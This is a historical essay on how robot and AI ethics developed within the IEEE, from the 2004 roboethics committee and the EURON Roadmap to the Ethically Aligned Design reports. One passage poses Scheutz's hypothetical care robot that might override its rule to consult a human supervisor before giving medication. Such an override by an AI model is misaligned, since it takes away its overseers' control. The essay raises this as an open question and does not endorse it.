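# From Roboethics to Ethically Aligned Design: How AI Ethics Developed within the IEEE, 2004 to 2026

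## Robot ethics in the Robotics and Automation Society, 2004 to 2015

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a large international association of engineers. In 2004, roboticists among its members set up a small committee on roboethics, the applied ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. In 2016, the IEEE's standards arm launched a far larger initiative on the ethics of both robots and artificial intelligence (AI) software.

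The two efforts began in parts of the IEEE with different powers. The Robotics and Automation Society (RAS) is the IEEE's society for roboticists. It publishes a magazine and holds conferences, including the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). Each of its Technical Committees is a group of volunteers who look after one topic. IEEE RAS lists special issues of journals, conference sessions and workshops as the aims of its committee on human-robot interaction. Such a committee can bring a subject to researchers' attention, but it cannot write a standard, which is a published specification that companies can adopt. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) writes the standards, and Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) points out that it is the body behind Wi-Fi. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

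### Sanremo and the Technical Committee

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist who headed the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. He introduced it publicly at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held at the Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. Veruggio (2005) argued in *The Birth of Roboethics* that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only when dramatic events forced them to, and that roboticists still had time to do better.

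The school organised the symposium with Paolo Dario's laboratory at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and with a theological institute in Rome under José Maria Galván, who had already been lecturing to roboticists on what he called "technoethics". The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who took part, found that some roboticists considered their work purely technical and felt no social responsibility for it. Others asked whether particular robots would behave well by current social conventions, and a few asked whether rich countries should develop robots differently to make them more useful to poor countries.

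The committee came directly out of this meeting. At the closing round table, according to Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), Kazuo Tanie, then president of RAS, proposed a committee on the subject within his society, and Henrik Christensen, the coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), proposed a workshop. RAS founded its Technical Committee on Roboethics in 2004, with Dario, Tanie and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology as co-chairs. Dario's laboratory had helped to organise the Sanremo symposium, and Arkin had attended with the American delegation.

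Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, reproduces the committee's statement of its scope, which has three parts:

- unintended military uses of the results of robotics research;
- the preservation of human integrity in contact with robots, including bionic systems that join machine parts to the body;
- the study and development of the concept of robot ethics itself.

The military item was an active concern for some members. The roboticist George Bekey had accepted several large contracts from the US Defense Department in the 1990s to support his laboratory. Bekey (2010) writes that he grew uneasy about military robots, and that his long-standing concern about the ethical use of technology led him to the committee.

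Veruggio and the Japanese roboticist Atsuo Takanishi later replaced Dario and Tanie as co-chairs, while Arkin stayed on. By 2013 IEEE RAS described the committee as in its third generation. An undated contact list in IEEE RAS's *Robot Ethics* names a later group: Jim Tørresen, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Praminda Caleb-Solly and Edson Prestes.

The committee's main activity was a series of workshops at ICRA. *Roboethics*, a chronology by the Barcelona robotics institute IRI, records the programme of the first, held in Barcelona in April 2005. The programme closely followed the committee's scope. Arkin spoke on robots and warfare, Dario on hybrid bionic systems, and Takanori Shibata on "artificial emotional creatures". Takanishi compared how people in Japan and Europe see robots, and Galván covered anthropology. Further workshops followed in Rome in 2007, Kobe in 2009 and Shanghai in 2011. The Kobe workshop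 added environmental questions and technical dependability. The Shanghai workshop covered topics ranging from decision procedures for moral behaviour to the job market and legal liability, and its organisers hoped to develop rules for "roboethical quality insurance" that would prevent unethical uses of robots.

None of this was binding. The IEEE RAS list of the committee's activities up to 2013 includes only workshops, conference sessions, articles and talks, and no code or guideline. The written rules of those years came from elsewhere. In 2010, experts convened by two British research councils drew up five principles for designers, builders and users of robots. South Korea's commerce ministry had announced a Robot Ethics Charter at the Rome conference in 2007, but ten years later IRI could find only a mock-up of a draft.

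### The EURON Roboethics Roadmap

The most detailed text to come out of this circle, Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), was a European document rather than an IEEE one. EURON funded the project in 2005, and the Scuola di Robotica coordinated it. The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the subject, their interest in applied ethics and their openness to other cultures. After discussion by email, each participant prepared a major contribution on their own specialty and shorter ones on other topics. They then met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. More than 50 scientists and scholars contributed. The co-chairs of the RAS committee held their own meeting during the sessions, and Veruggio presented the finished Roadmap at the committee's 2007 workshop.

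The Roadmap covers only about the next ten years, so it leaves out robot consciousness, free will and rights as premature. It is also limited to the ethics of human beings. The Genoa group knew of proposals to give robots moral rules of their own, but held that such rules would lack a foundation until roboethics had become established in society. Veruggio calls the Roadmap a preliminary list of sensitive problems and says it cannot be a declaration of principles, because the group was not an institutional committee entitled to issue one.

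The core of the document is a classification of robots into eight types, with benefits, problems and recommendations for each. Seven of the types appear here with some of their entries.

| Type of robot | Some problems | Some recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced production systems | Lost jobs; technical dependability | Welfare policies and education to help workers change jobs |
| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Behaviour made unpredictable by machine learning; privacy; liability | Update safety standards; monitor the mental health of lonely people in automated homes |
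| Network robotics | Hacking; essential services that depend on complex systems | Update international standards for fault tolerance |
| Outdoor robotics | Conversion of civilian robots to military use; overuse of natural resources | Research into effects on nature |
| Health care | Cost; fatal breakdowns in surgery | A joint committee with bioethicists |
| Military robotics | Unpredictable behaviour; liability for crimes | Public debate; working groups on compliance with international rules |
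| Education and entertainment | Children who confuse the artificial with the natural; attachment to sexual robots | Psychologists to monitor the effects of robot toys |

The eighth type, the humanoid, illustrates the method. The analysis starts from the humanoid's purpose, which is to work beside people in homes, hospitals and offices. To do that, it has to tell people from objects, learn about its surroundings and learn from the results of its own actions. Its designers supply the initial models of the world, and experience then alters its behaviour. The Roadmap therefore concludes, without any science-fiction assumption about consciousness, that a humanoid will sometimes act in ways its designers could not predict.

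They then list the benefits, such as companionship and help for ageing populations, and the problems. The technical problems are that the robot's internal evaluations may be unreliable, its decisions may be impossible to trace, and someone with bad intentions may take control of it. The social problems include unemployment, emotional attachment, fear, and the use of humanoids to control people.

The recommendations are the most concrete in the document. They call for working groups inside standards committees to study international technical and legal rules for commercial robots, on five points:

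- **Safety:** operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly.
- **Security:** hardware and software keys should block improper use.
- **Traceability:** a recorder like an aircraft's black box should document what the robot does.
- **Identifiability:** robots should carry serial numbers, as cars do.
- **Privacy:** the robot should encrypt the sensitive data it needs or collects.

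These measures address the technical problems fairly well but hardly address the social ones. Suppose a humanoid in a care home, after months of learning, changes how it lifts residents and injures one. The recorder would show what the robot did and the serial number would identify it, but neither would settle whether the manufacturer, the care home or the programmer was responsible. Nor would they address the problem of a resident growing attached to the robot. For such problems, the proposal offers only training for engineers and an appeal to the spirit of the World Robot Declaration, a short statement issued in Fukuoka, Japan, in 2004, which describes future robots as partners of human beings. The proposal also calls for work in standards committees, but the RAS committee had no power to write standards.

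### Three levels of ethics in robotics

In March 2011 the RAS magazine, *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, published its first special issue on roboethics. By then people from several disciplines were using similar terms for different things. The guest editors, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos, tried to sort these out in *Roboethics* by separating three levels.

They define roboethics as a branch of applied ethics, comparable to bioethics, that deals with the questions robots raise for human dignity, rights and social life. Humans must answer these questions. Machine ethics, which they also call robot ethics, concerns the code of conduct that designers build into a robot's AI so that it behaves acceptably around people. They use "robot's ethics", with a possessive, for the morality of a hypothetical robot that had a conscience, could choose freely and fully understood the consequences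 of its choices. They regard this last level as speculation and leave it out of the issue.

For example, whether a hospital should use a robot to hand out medicine is a question of roboethics. A rule in the robot's software against exceeding the prescribed dose belongs to machine ethics. Blaming the robot itself for an overdose would make sense only at the level of robot's ethics.

The editors argue that a robot's human makers bear the moral responsibility for what it does, because a robot is a tool with no awareness of the choices they built into it. A moral agent would need to understand what it was doing and be free to do otherwise, and in their view no existing robot meets that condition. Machine ethics does not change this, since people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour before anyone can program it. Veruggio had been blunter the year before in an interview, *Ethical and societal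 guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010), where he denied that roboethics was any kind of "ethical chip". He also suggested writing a robot's intelligence with an asterisk, as "intelligence*", so that nobody would mistake it for the human kind.

The philosopher John Sullins did not accept the premise. In a 2006 paper included in Capurro's survey, he argued that a robot could be a moral agent without being a person. It would have to be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, behave in ways that observers could explain only by ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and show through its conduct that it understood a responsibility to others. Robots of the time were far from meeting the last condition, so the disagreement made little practical difference.

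Robots that learn from experience posed the more pressing difficulty, because even if responsibility always lies with human beings, it may be unclear which ones. In the same year Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini examined why nobody can fully predict or explain such a robot's behaviour, and what this means for assigning blame when it causes damage. Peter Asaro proposed looking to legal theory instead of moral theory, arguing that the practical aim is to prevent harm and to stop people from escaping responsibility unjustly. These papers bear on a weakness in the editorial, which establishes that the robot is not to blame but gives no method for dividing the blame among designers, owners and users.

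AI was thus part of the discussion well before the IEEE launched an initiative that covered AI. The Roadmap names machine learning as a source of unpredictable behaviour in domestic and military robots. *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010) describes theoretical and practical limits on our ability to explain, predict and control robots that learn. The 2011 editorial anticipates a time when every machine will contain AI and be networked, and it warns of robots that learn their users' tastes and habits. But nearly all of this discussion concerns AI inside robots. None of the Roadmap's eight types covers a program that screens loan applications or ranks news stories. This is probably the largest difference in subject matter between the roboethics of these years and the work the IEEE began in 2016.

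### From military to social robots

The special issue already showed a change of interest. Two articles dealt with robots that care for or keep company with patients, children and old people. Another reported on DustCart, a mobile robot that collected rubbish bags in a small Italian town, and on the legal and social questions the trial raised. Łichocki and colleagues included lethal robots in their survey of the literature, but the editors left fuller treatment of military robotics to later issues, even though unintended military use came first in the committee's scope.

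The committee described this change two years later, in the magazine's December 2013 issue. In *What Is Robot Ethics?*, Scheutz (2013) wrote that military robots had at first been a main focus, especially whether an autonomous robot should ever decide to use lethal force, and that social robots had since become increasingly important. This was more a shift of emphasis than a new subject, since Shibata had spoken on emotional robots at the first workshop in 2005.

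Scheutz's example is a robot looking after an elderly person who is in agonising pain. Its goal is to reduce the pain, so it offers to help the patient find a better position in bed, but the patient asks for medication instead. The robot must consult a human supervisor before giving any, but its repeated calls go unanswered. It can leave the patient in pain or break its rule, and it may have good reason to think the medicine would not harm this patient. Scheutz asks whether such a robot should be able to override rules, and whether it needs some general ethical understanding to justify what it does.

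That is a question of machine ethics, which the Roadmap had deliberately set aside seven years earlier. The committee was now called "Robot Ethics". Scheutz wrote that the field had settled none of these questions and still lacked an integrated method of its own, though researchers had begun experiments on how people judge robots in ethical situations. In 2015, at a large robotics conference in Hamburg, Bekey spoke on robot ethics in the era of self-driving cars.

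## The launch of the Global Initiative and the people behind it, 2015 to 2017

By 2015, concern with ethics had reached the leadership of RAS. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist who was the society's president in 2014 and 2015, devoted his September 2015 column in its magazine to the subject. In *On the Ethics of Research and Practice in Robotics and Automation* (2015), he wrote that roboticists bear at least a moral responsibility for the outcome of their work, and sometimes for public misconceptions that their statements create. He also reminded readers of the Sanremo symposium and the Technical Committee. Fifteen months later he was chairing a far larger IEEE effort on ethics, which belonged to IEEE SA rather than RAS.

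### From a proposal to a public launch

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017) dates the first discussions and ad hoc work to late 2015. The date is probably reliable because Newman was a senior director at IEEE SA, but his slides do not name the people involved.

John Havens, an American writer on technology and wellbeing, recalls the Initiative's origins in Economic.bg's interview *From professional actor to AI missionary*. He says that the IEEE invited him to speak at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, and that he then pitched the idea of a code of ethics for AI. He places the Initiative's first report in 2015, a year too early, but other evidence fits his story. On 3 October 2015 he published an article on the news site Mashable titled "Creating a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence". An early biography, EU Agenda's *John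 C. Havens*, describes the Initiative as preparing a "Charter Code of Conduct". That plan had changed by December 2016, when the Initiative issued Version 1 of its report, *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), with a notice that it was not a code of conduct.

IEEE SA made the project public in April 2016 as the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. It placed the Initiative in Industry Connections, a programme in which organisations and individuals work out ideas that may later become standards. IEEE invited anyone dedicated to ethics in the design of such systems to join, alone or for an organisation. Committees would propose standards projects and language for codes of conduct, and an executive committee would guide them.

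This gave the Initiative a regular route into standards work, which the Technical Committee had lacked. The Initiative could not issue a standard itself, but its members could recommend a project. If IEEE SA approved the project, a separate working group would write the text.

In *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017), an issue of IEEE Standards University's magazine on standards education, IEEE SA's managing director, Konstantinos Karachalios, gave two reasons for the launch. IEEE SA wanted to move beyond both fear and "uncritical admiration" of autonomous and intelligent technologies, and to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation and reduce fear. These are partly arguments about public confidence, which was outside the Technical Committee's scope. But Karachalios, whose doctorate was in nuclear reactor safety, also warned that building first and considering the harm later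 could take humanity where nobody wants to go. Veruggio had made much the same argument in 2005.

Havens became the Initiative's executive director. He had been a professional actor for fifteen years and later an executive at a public relations firm. Chatila, the only roboticist among the four leaders, chaired the executive committee. Its vice-chair, Kay Firth-Butterfield, was an English barrister and part-time judge who had co-founded a consortium on AI law and policy at the University of Texas. According to a profile by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she had worked on human rights and human trafficking before she turned to AI. In 2016 she also led the ethics advisory panel of the AI company Lucid.ai, according to CXOTalk's *Kay Firth-Butterfield, University of Texas, Austin*.

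Participants first met in person in The Hague at the end of August 2016. IEEE had planned the meeting for the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence rather than a robotics conference such as ICRA. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, described the gathering in Robohub. He knew many of the people there, but more were strangers to him, including philosophers, lawyers, social scientists, diplomats and people from the United Nations, the US State Department and the World Economic Forum. He estimated that about 40% of the group were women and noticed plenty of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Most other meetings took place by phone, on what he called a very demanding timetable. Winfield doubted that the group could have gone "from nothing" to a published report by December without Havens's energy.

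Membership in the Initiative was open, and more than 100 experts had joined by December 2016. The Initiative acknowledged in *Ethically Aligned Design* that most of them came from North America and Europe. A year later IEEE counted more than 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil.

### The changes of name

The Initiative covered more than its first name implied. "Design of Autonomous Systems" suggests drones, driverless cars and robots, but the April 2016 announcement listed machine learning, affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotions) and "algorithmically-based programs" in general. From the start, the Initiative therefore included software that was not part of a robot, which the EURON Roadmap had left out.

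By December 2016 the name had become the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems. The new name put AI first and made clear that the initiative covered software without a physical body. The committee on general principles applied its section of EAD both to physical robots, such as care robots and driverless cars, and to "software AIs", such as medical diagnosis systems, personal assistants and chatbots. The new name also dropped the phrase "in the Design of", which suited a report with sections on law, employment, personal data and weapons, where much of the difficulty lies outside the designer's control.

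Chatila and colleagues explained this wider field to roboticists in an article in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* in March 2017. The opening, which survives in Lifeboat Foundation's *IEEE Global Initiative Aims to Advance Ethical Design of AI*, gives five examples:

- learning algorithms that collect personal data, which others then use without consent;
- autonomous weapons, under discussion at the United Nations;
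- robots that stimulate emotions in vulnerable people;
- research projects to develop humanoid robots;
- AI systems that evaluate people.

They wrote that one could see these as great achievements or as dangers to human freedom and dignity. They argued that AI and autonomous systems must work properly and also respect people's moral values, because society will not get the full benefit of systems it does not trust. Anyone who had followed the Technical Committee's workshops would have recognized the three examples in the middle of the list. The first and last concern software that does not have to involve a robot, and they show what the Initiative was now asking roboticists to consider.

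The third name, the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, was in use by November 2017, when it appeared in an Intellectual Property Watch (2017) report on new standards projects. It combined AI and autonomous systems into a single category, which the IEEE abbreviates as A/IS. The second name had listed them separately, although a driverless car is both. The change added no new class of machine, and the Initiative had already used the phrase "autonomous and intelligent systems" in its 2016 mission statement.

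The mission statement changed along with the name. In 2016 the aim was to educate, train and empower "every technologist"; by December 2017 it was to do this for "every stakeholder" involved in design and development. This broadened the mission less than the wording suggests, because the Initiative had defined a technologist as anyone involved in the research, design, manufacture or "messaging" of these systems. The list of standards projects is better evidence of how far attention had moved from robotics. Eleven projects were under way in December 2017, numbered P7000 to P7010, and only two had robotics in their titles.

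### The overlap in people

The Initiative printed lists of its members as of 13 December 2016 at the back of EAD. The table compares those lists with each person's earlier work in robotics.

| Person | Earlier role in robotics | Role in the Initiative, December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Arkin | Founding co-chair of the Technical Committee | Executive committee; co-chair, Affective Computing; member, Economics/Humanitarian Issues |
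| Matthias Scheutz | Wrote the Technical Committee's 2013 article | Member, Affective Computing |
| Edson Prestes | Roboticist in Brazil; on an undated contact list of the Technical Committee | Member, Embedding Values and Affective Computing |
| Mike Van der Loos | Co-editor of the 2011 special issue on roboethics | Member, Embedding Values |
| Raja Chatila | President of RAS, 2014 to 2015 | Chair of the executive committee; co-chair, Methodologies; member, Embedding Values |
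| Raj Madhavan | RAS vice president, 2012 to 2015; chair of its standards activities, 2010 to 2015 | Executive committee; chair, Economics/Humanitarian Issues |
| Alan Winfield | Professor at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory | Co-chair, General Principles and Standards; member, Embedding Values |
| AJung Moon | Co-founder of the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank | Executive committee; co-chair, Embedding Values |
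| Gianmarco Veruggio | Introduced "roboethics"; co-chair of the Technical Committee | None found |

Arkin is the only person known to have both led the Technical Committee and taken a senior post in the Initiative. Scheutz was also associated with the committee but held no chair in the Initiative. The contact list is undated, so Prestes may have joined the Technical Committee before or after the Initiative. Van der Loos may have co-chaired the committee. IEEE RAS cites the 2011 editorial he wrote with Veruggio and Solis as work involving the committee's co-chairs, but it doesn't specify which of the three held that office.

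Chatila and Madhavan came from the leadership of RAS, but their biographies do not list them as members of the committee. Winfield and Moon had worked on robot ethics outside the committee.

Veruggio and two other early co-chairs, Paolo Dario and Atsuo Takanishi, are not listed on the executive committee, the eight committees that wrote EAD, or the four new committees that were preparing material for the next version.

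Roboticists nevertheless had considerable influence. In December 2016, four of the thirteen people chairing or co-chairing the eight writing committees were roboticists: Chatila, Madhavan, Moon and Winfield. None of the four is among the Technical Committee's known co-chairs. The fifteen-member executive committee included Arkin, Chatila, Madhavan and Moon, and most of its other members came from law, AI research, industry or other parts of the IEEE.

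Some philosophers from the older debates joined the Initiative's committees. John Sullins, who had argued that a robot could be a moral agent, joined the committees on embedding values and on affective computing. Peter Asaro, who had looked to legal theory for ways to assign responsibility, joined the committee on autonomous weapons. Rafael Capurro, whose 2011 survey had covered the whole field, joined a new committee on classical ethics.

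The newcomers were most numerous on subjects that roboethics had treated briefly or left out. Firth-Butterfield and Derek Jinks of the University of Texas led a law committee of seventeen, mostly legal scholars and practising lawyers. Michelle Dennedy, chief privacy officer of Cisco, co-chaired the committee on personal data with Havens. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher then at IBM, and Moon led the work on embedding values. Another committee dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across many kinds of task. None of its six members was a roboticist. They included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Paul Christiano.

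Even the work on military robots, the first item in the Technical Committee's scope, was done by other people. Mallah chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, whose members included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Horvitz. Arkin, who had written a book on lethal robots, worked on emotion and economics instead.

At least two of the standards groups also had leaders from outside robotics. Havens chaired the working group for P7000, on ethical concerns in system design, with Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, as vice-chair. By November 2017 Havens also chaired P7010, on measures of wellbeing, which the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society sponsored. At the end of 2016 Winfield co-chaired the Initiative's Standards Committee, which helped members prepare proposals.

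### The question of descent

Karachalios wrote that IEEE SA launched the Initiative, and Havens's early biography calls it a project that IEEE SA created. The April 2016 announcement placed it within a broader IEEE effort on ethics in technology and did not mention RAS. Arkin's and Chatila's involvement does not make the Initiative an offshoot of the Technical Committee, and no document found for this report credits the committee with founding or commissioning it.

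In EAD, the Initiative acknowledges the Technical Committee as one of many outside influences, thanking it for "seminal efforts" in the same sentence as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several others. A group would be unlikely to thank its founder this way, so the committee probably did not found the Initiative.

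Chatila had good reason to mention a direct link if there was one, and he had an opportunity in January 2017. *CERNA Mission and Context* (Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues, 2017) summarised the recommendations of a French commission on research ethics and began with a short history of the field. It listed the RAS committee of 2004, the special issue of 2011, several European projects and then the "major initiative" that the IEEE launched in 2016, but did not claim that one had led to another. The Technical Committee's page does not mention the Initiative either, but its text dates from about 2013, before the Initiative existed.

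Other participants traced the work to different sources. Winfield named the British principles of robotics as the Initiative's "modest but influential predecessor", and called the EURON Roadmap a rare earlier effort that extended beyond one country. Greg Adamson, who sat on the executive committee, traced the work to the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology, whose forerunner dates from 1972. In his short history of ethics in the IEEE, he goes from that society to the Global Initiative without mentioning the roboticists' committee.

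The evidence therefore suggests that the Technical Committee and the Initiative had people in common, but not that one grew out of the other. A few members of the Committee, and a larger number of roboticists connected with it, joined the Initiative, which IEEE SA had created, probably after a proposal from Havens. RAS helped to publicise the Initiative's work by advertising a webinar on EAD in January 2017 and introducing Chatila as the Initiative's chair and a past president of RAS.

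## The Ethically Aligned Design reports, 2016 to 2019

The Global Initiative could have taken up the Technical Committee's ideas even though the committee did not found it. The Initiative's main report, *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), is the best evidence of whether it did. The Initiative published two drafts for public comment, Version 1 in December 2016 and Version 2 in December 2017, and the First Edition in March 2019.

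In all three reports, a committee names an "issue", explains the background and recommends what to do about it. Some issues are phrased as questions and others as complaints. For example, the committee on design methods listed "Ethics is not part of degree programs" as an issue in Version 1.

### How the committees wrote the reports

Each committee drafted its own section. By IEEE's count, Version 1 contained more than eighty issues and recommendations, the latter called "candidate" because the members were still debating them. The Initiative took comments by email until 6 March 2017 and planned to consider them at a meeting in Austin, Texas, that June.

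The Initiative received more than 200 pages of comments on Version 1 and more than 300 on Version 2. IEEE published the submissions, changing only their font and spacing. The Initiative had meant to deal with every comment on Version 1 directly, but it admitted in IEEE's *Executive Summary* of Version 2 (2017) that the response had "(happily) overwhelmed" it. Many people had asked for consistent definitions, so it set up a committee to write a glossary.

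| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 December 2016 | December 2017 | March 2019 |
| People involved, by the Initiative's count | Over 100 | More than 250 | More than 1,000 |
| Sections written by committees | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| General principles | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Status of the advice | Candidate recommendations | Candidate recommendations | Recommendations |

The report also grew, from 136 pages in Version 1 to 291 in the First Edition. The participant counts cover the whole Initiative, and far fewer people worked on any one chapter. The First Edition credits 22 people with the chapter on general principles, including an engineering student and an investment analyst. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society (RAS) congratulated its members on their part in the work in *Now Available Ethically Aligned Design First Edition*, noting that many of them had chaired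 groups or contributed as experts.

In 2017 the Initiative planned to have committees vote on each candidate recommendation and expected to arrange the final report by theme. The First Edition still has one chapter for each committee, and its account of the process reports no vote results. It describes a review of the chapters' consistency, maturity and fit with IEEE policy statements. The IEEE SA Board of Governors then endorsed the work and offered it to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance". Even so, the First Edition carries a notice that its views are not necessarily IEEE policy.

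### From four principles to eight

Version 1 had four general principles: human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. In Version 2 the Initiative renamed the first "human rights" and the second "accountability", narrowed the fourth to awareness of misuse, and added well-being. The First Edition kept these five and added data agency, effectiveness and competence. Its eight principles are:

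1. Human rights: systems should respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. Well-being: the people who create a system should treat an increase in human well-being as a main test of its success.
3. Data agency: people should be able to access their data and share it securely, so that they keep control over their identity.
4. Effectiveness: creators and operators should provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose.
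5. Transparency: it should always be possible to discover the basis of a particular decision.
6. Accountability: a system should provide an unambiguous rationale for its decisions.
7. Awareness of misuse: creators should guard against misuse and other risks once a system is in operation.
8. Competence: creators should specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators should meet that standard.

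The new principles gave more duties to operators. Under the competence principle, for example, a hospital that uses diagnostic software should write down who may use it, what training they need and when they should overrule it. Under the well-being principle, the committee wanted designers to use accepted measures of well-being as well as profit or economic growth. It argued that a product can be legal, profitable and safe and still damage people's mental health or their sense of themselves.

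Under human rights, the committee added two recommendations to those in Version 1, that these systems should always be subordinate to human judgement and control, and that for the foreseeable future nobody should grant them rights equal to human rights. The editors of the 2011 special issue on roboethics had taken a similar position, treating robots as tools and placing moral responsibility on human beings.

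### Transparency, from issue to recommendation

In IEEE's *General Principles* (2016), the opening section of Version 1, the committee asked, for example, how to ensure that AI and autonomous systems are transparent. It defined a system as transparent if people can find out why it made a given decision or, for a robot, took a given action.

The committee said transparency matters because systems such as medical diagnosis software and driverless cars can injure people, and users who do not understand such a system face a greater risk of harm. After an accident, it may also be hard to decide who was responsible, because development is often spread among many parties. Users, certifiers, accident investigators, courts and the wider public therefore each need a different kind of transparency.

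The committee therefore made a single recommendation, for new standards that set measurable, testable levels of transparency. It also suggested mechanisms for three of the groups. Suppose a care robot refuses to help a resident out of bed, and the resident tries to get up alone and falls. The resident could have pressed a "why-did-you-do-that button" to hear the robot's reason. A certification agency would have examined the robot's algorithms, and how its makers had verified them, before it entered the home. An investigator could read the robot's stored sensor data and internal states, as air accident investigators read a flight recorder.

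The EURON Roadmap had recommended a similar recorder for humanoids in 2006. The testable levels go further, because an outsider could use them to judge whether a robot complies.

In the First Edition the committee kept the recommendation almost word for word but removed the label "candidate". It also conceded that transparency may take up a significant part of the resources needed to develop a system, and that some tasks "may defy simple explanation". The committee pointed to P7001, an IEEE standards project on transparency, as a response to its recommendation. But IEEE SA had approved that project before Version 1 came out, so the public comments may have influenced the standard but not the decision to start work on it.

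### What the chapters kept and added

The number of pages on each subject gives a rough idea of how the Initiative's interests changed. The figures for the First Edition include notes and lists of contributors.

| Subject | Pages in Version 1 | Pages in the First Edition | Earlier treatment in roboethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | None | First item in the Technical Committee's scope |
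| Embedding values in machines | 14 | 29 | Machine ethics, which the Roadmap set aside |
| Affective computing | None | 20 | Emotional robots; attachment to robots |
| Artificial general intelligence | 7 | None | Not among the Roadmap's topics |
| Personal data | 12 | 14 | Privacy of the data that robots collect |
| Economics and development | 9 | 29 | Lost jobs |
| Law | 6 | 71 | Liability for accidents |
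| Classical ethics | None | 32 | Comparisons between cultures |
| Well-being measures | None | 22 | None as a separate topic |
| Policy | None | 13 | Scattered recommendations |

The work on embedded values and on emotion continued older debates most directly. The committee on embedding values proposed identifying the norms of the community in which a system will work, building them into the system, and then evaluating whether the result matches what people there expect. It argued that norms depend on the task as well as the community. A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, for example, may need to speak openly in a private house but discreetly on a hospital ward. The committee also conceded in Version 1 that nobody was yet sure how to build such norms into a computer's architecture, which was the central problem of machine ethics.

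The affective computing committee held that a system should not cause harm by amplifying or dampening people's emotions. Roboticists had discussed emotional attachment since their first workshop in 2005. Ronald Arkin, a founding co-chair of the Technical Committee, co-chaired the affective computing committee through Version 2. By 2019 the philosopher John Sullins had replaced him, and Arkin was no longer on the executive committee.

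Most of the growth was in subjects where robots matter less. Coverage of law grew from six pages in Version 1 to almost a quarter of the First Edition. It includes the Memphis police department's use of software to forecast crime and a dispute over the source code of DNA analysis software in New York. On personal data, the principles committee described "consent fatigue", in which people click through long, unreadable terms because they want the service. It recommended that organisations test software agents, each belonging to an individual, that would decide case by case who may use which of that person's data and for what purpose.

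The Initiative's definitions allowed for this range. In the First Edition, it avoided the term "AI" as too vague and preferred "autonomous and intelligent systems". Under its definitions, a system is intelligent if it uses algorithms and data to deal with complex problems and can improve by evaluating its earlier decisions. A system is autonomous within a domain if it can still do its task when conditions in that domain change. A program that screens loan applications could meet both definitions even though it has no physical body.

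The First Edition includes much of what roboethicists had discussed, but those subjects make up less than half of it. The Roadmap had treated privacy, unemployment and liability as problems that robots might cause. The Initiative made each of them a separate subject, but stopped treating weapons as one.

### The chapters on weapons and general AI

Version 1 had a section on autonomous weapons and another on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The weapons committee listed eleven issues. It warned that users could deploy such weapons covertly, that learning would make them harder to predict, and that automation could make conflicts escalate quickly. It asked technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons benefits society, and it recommended audit trails to support that control.

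The AGI committee compared the possible effects of future systems with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that adding safety features later may be difficult.

Both subjects stayed in Version 2, under the heading "Future Technology Concerns", but the tone on AGI was more sceptical. In IEEE's summary, the Initiative put the word "alleged" before the term and attributed the danger to "some theories". In the same passage, however, it warned that it is probably impossible to align every design for AGI with human interests.

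Neither chapter appears in the First Edition. In the acknowledgements, the Initiative wrote that it had been unable to include them, or a third chapter on extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), "for timing reasons". The committees were still at work, and IEEE had not yet accepted the chapters. Once it did, they could appear in EAD or in another IEEE publication, but the Initiative gave no date.

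This does not explain why only these three chapters were late. Elsewhere in the First Edition, the Initiative mentions that the review considered IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. That could have slowed a chapter on weapons in particular, but the Initiative does not say that it did, and the delay may have had an ordinary cause.

Work on weapons continued elsewhere in IEEE SA, which convened an expert group in 2020. In 2021, the group published a report on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons. A later IEEE white paper on defence systems builds on both that report and EAD. The white paper dates EAD to 2019 but links to Version 2, the last version with a section on weapons.

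### Objections and replies

Many people who commented on Version 1 found it too "Western". The Initiative agreed, and the summary of Version 2 attributed this to where its first members came from. The Initiative recruited more widely, commissioned a report on AI ethics in the newer members' regions, and added a committee on classical ethics. That committee's chapter in the First Edition discusses Buddhist, Confucian, Ubuntu and Shinto traditions alongside Western philosophy. This was a substantial response, although most of the general principles would probably have read much the same without it.

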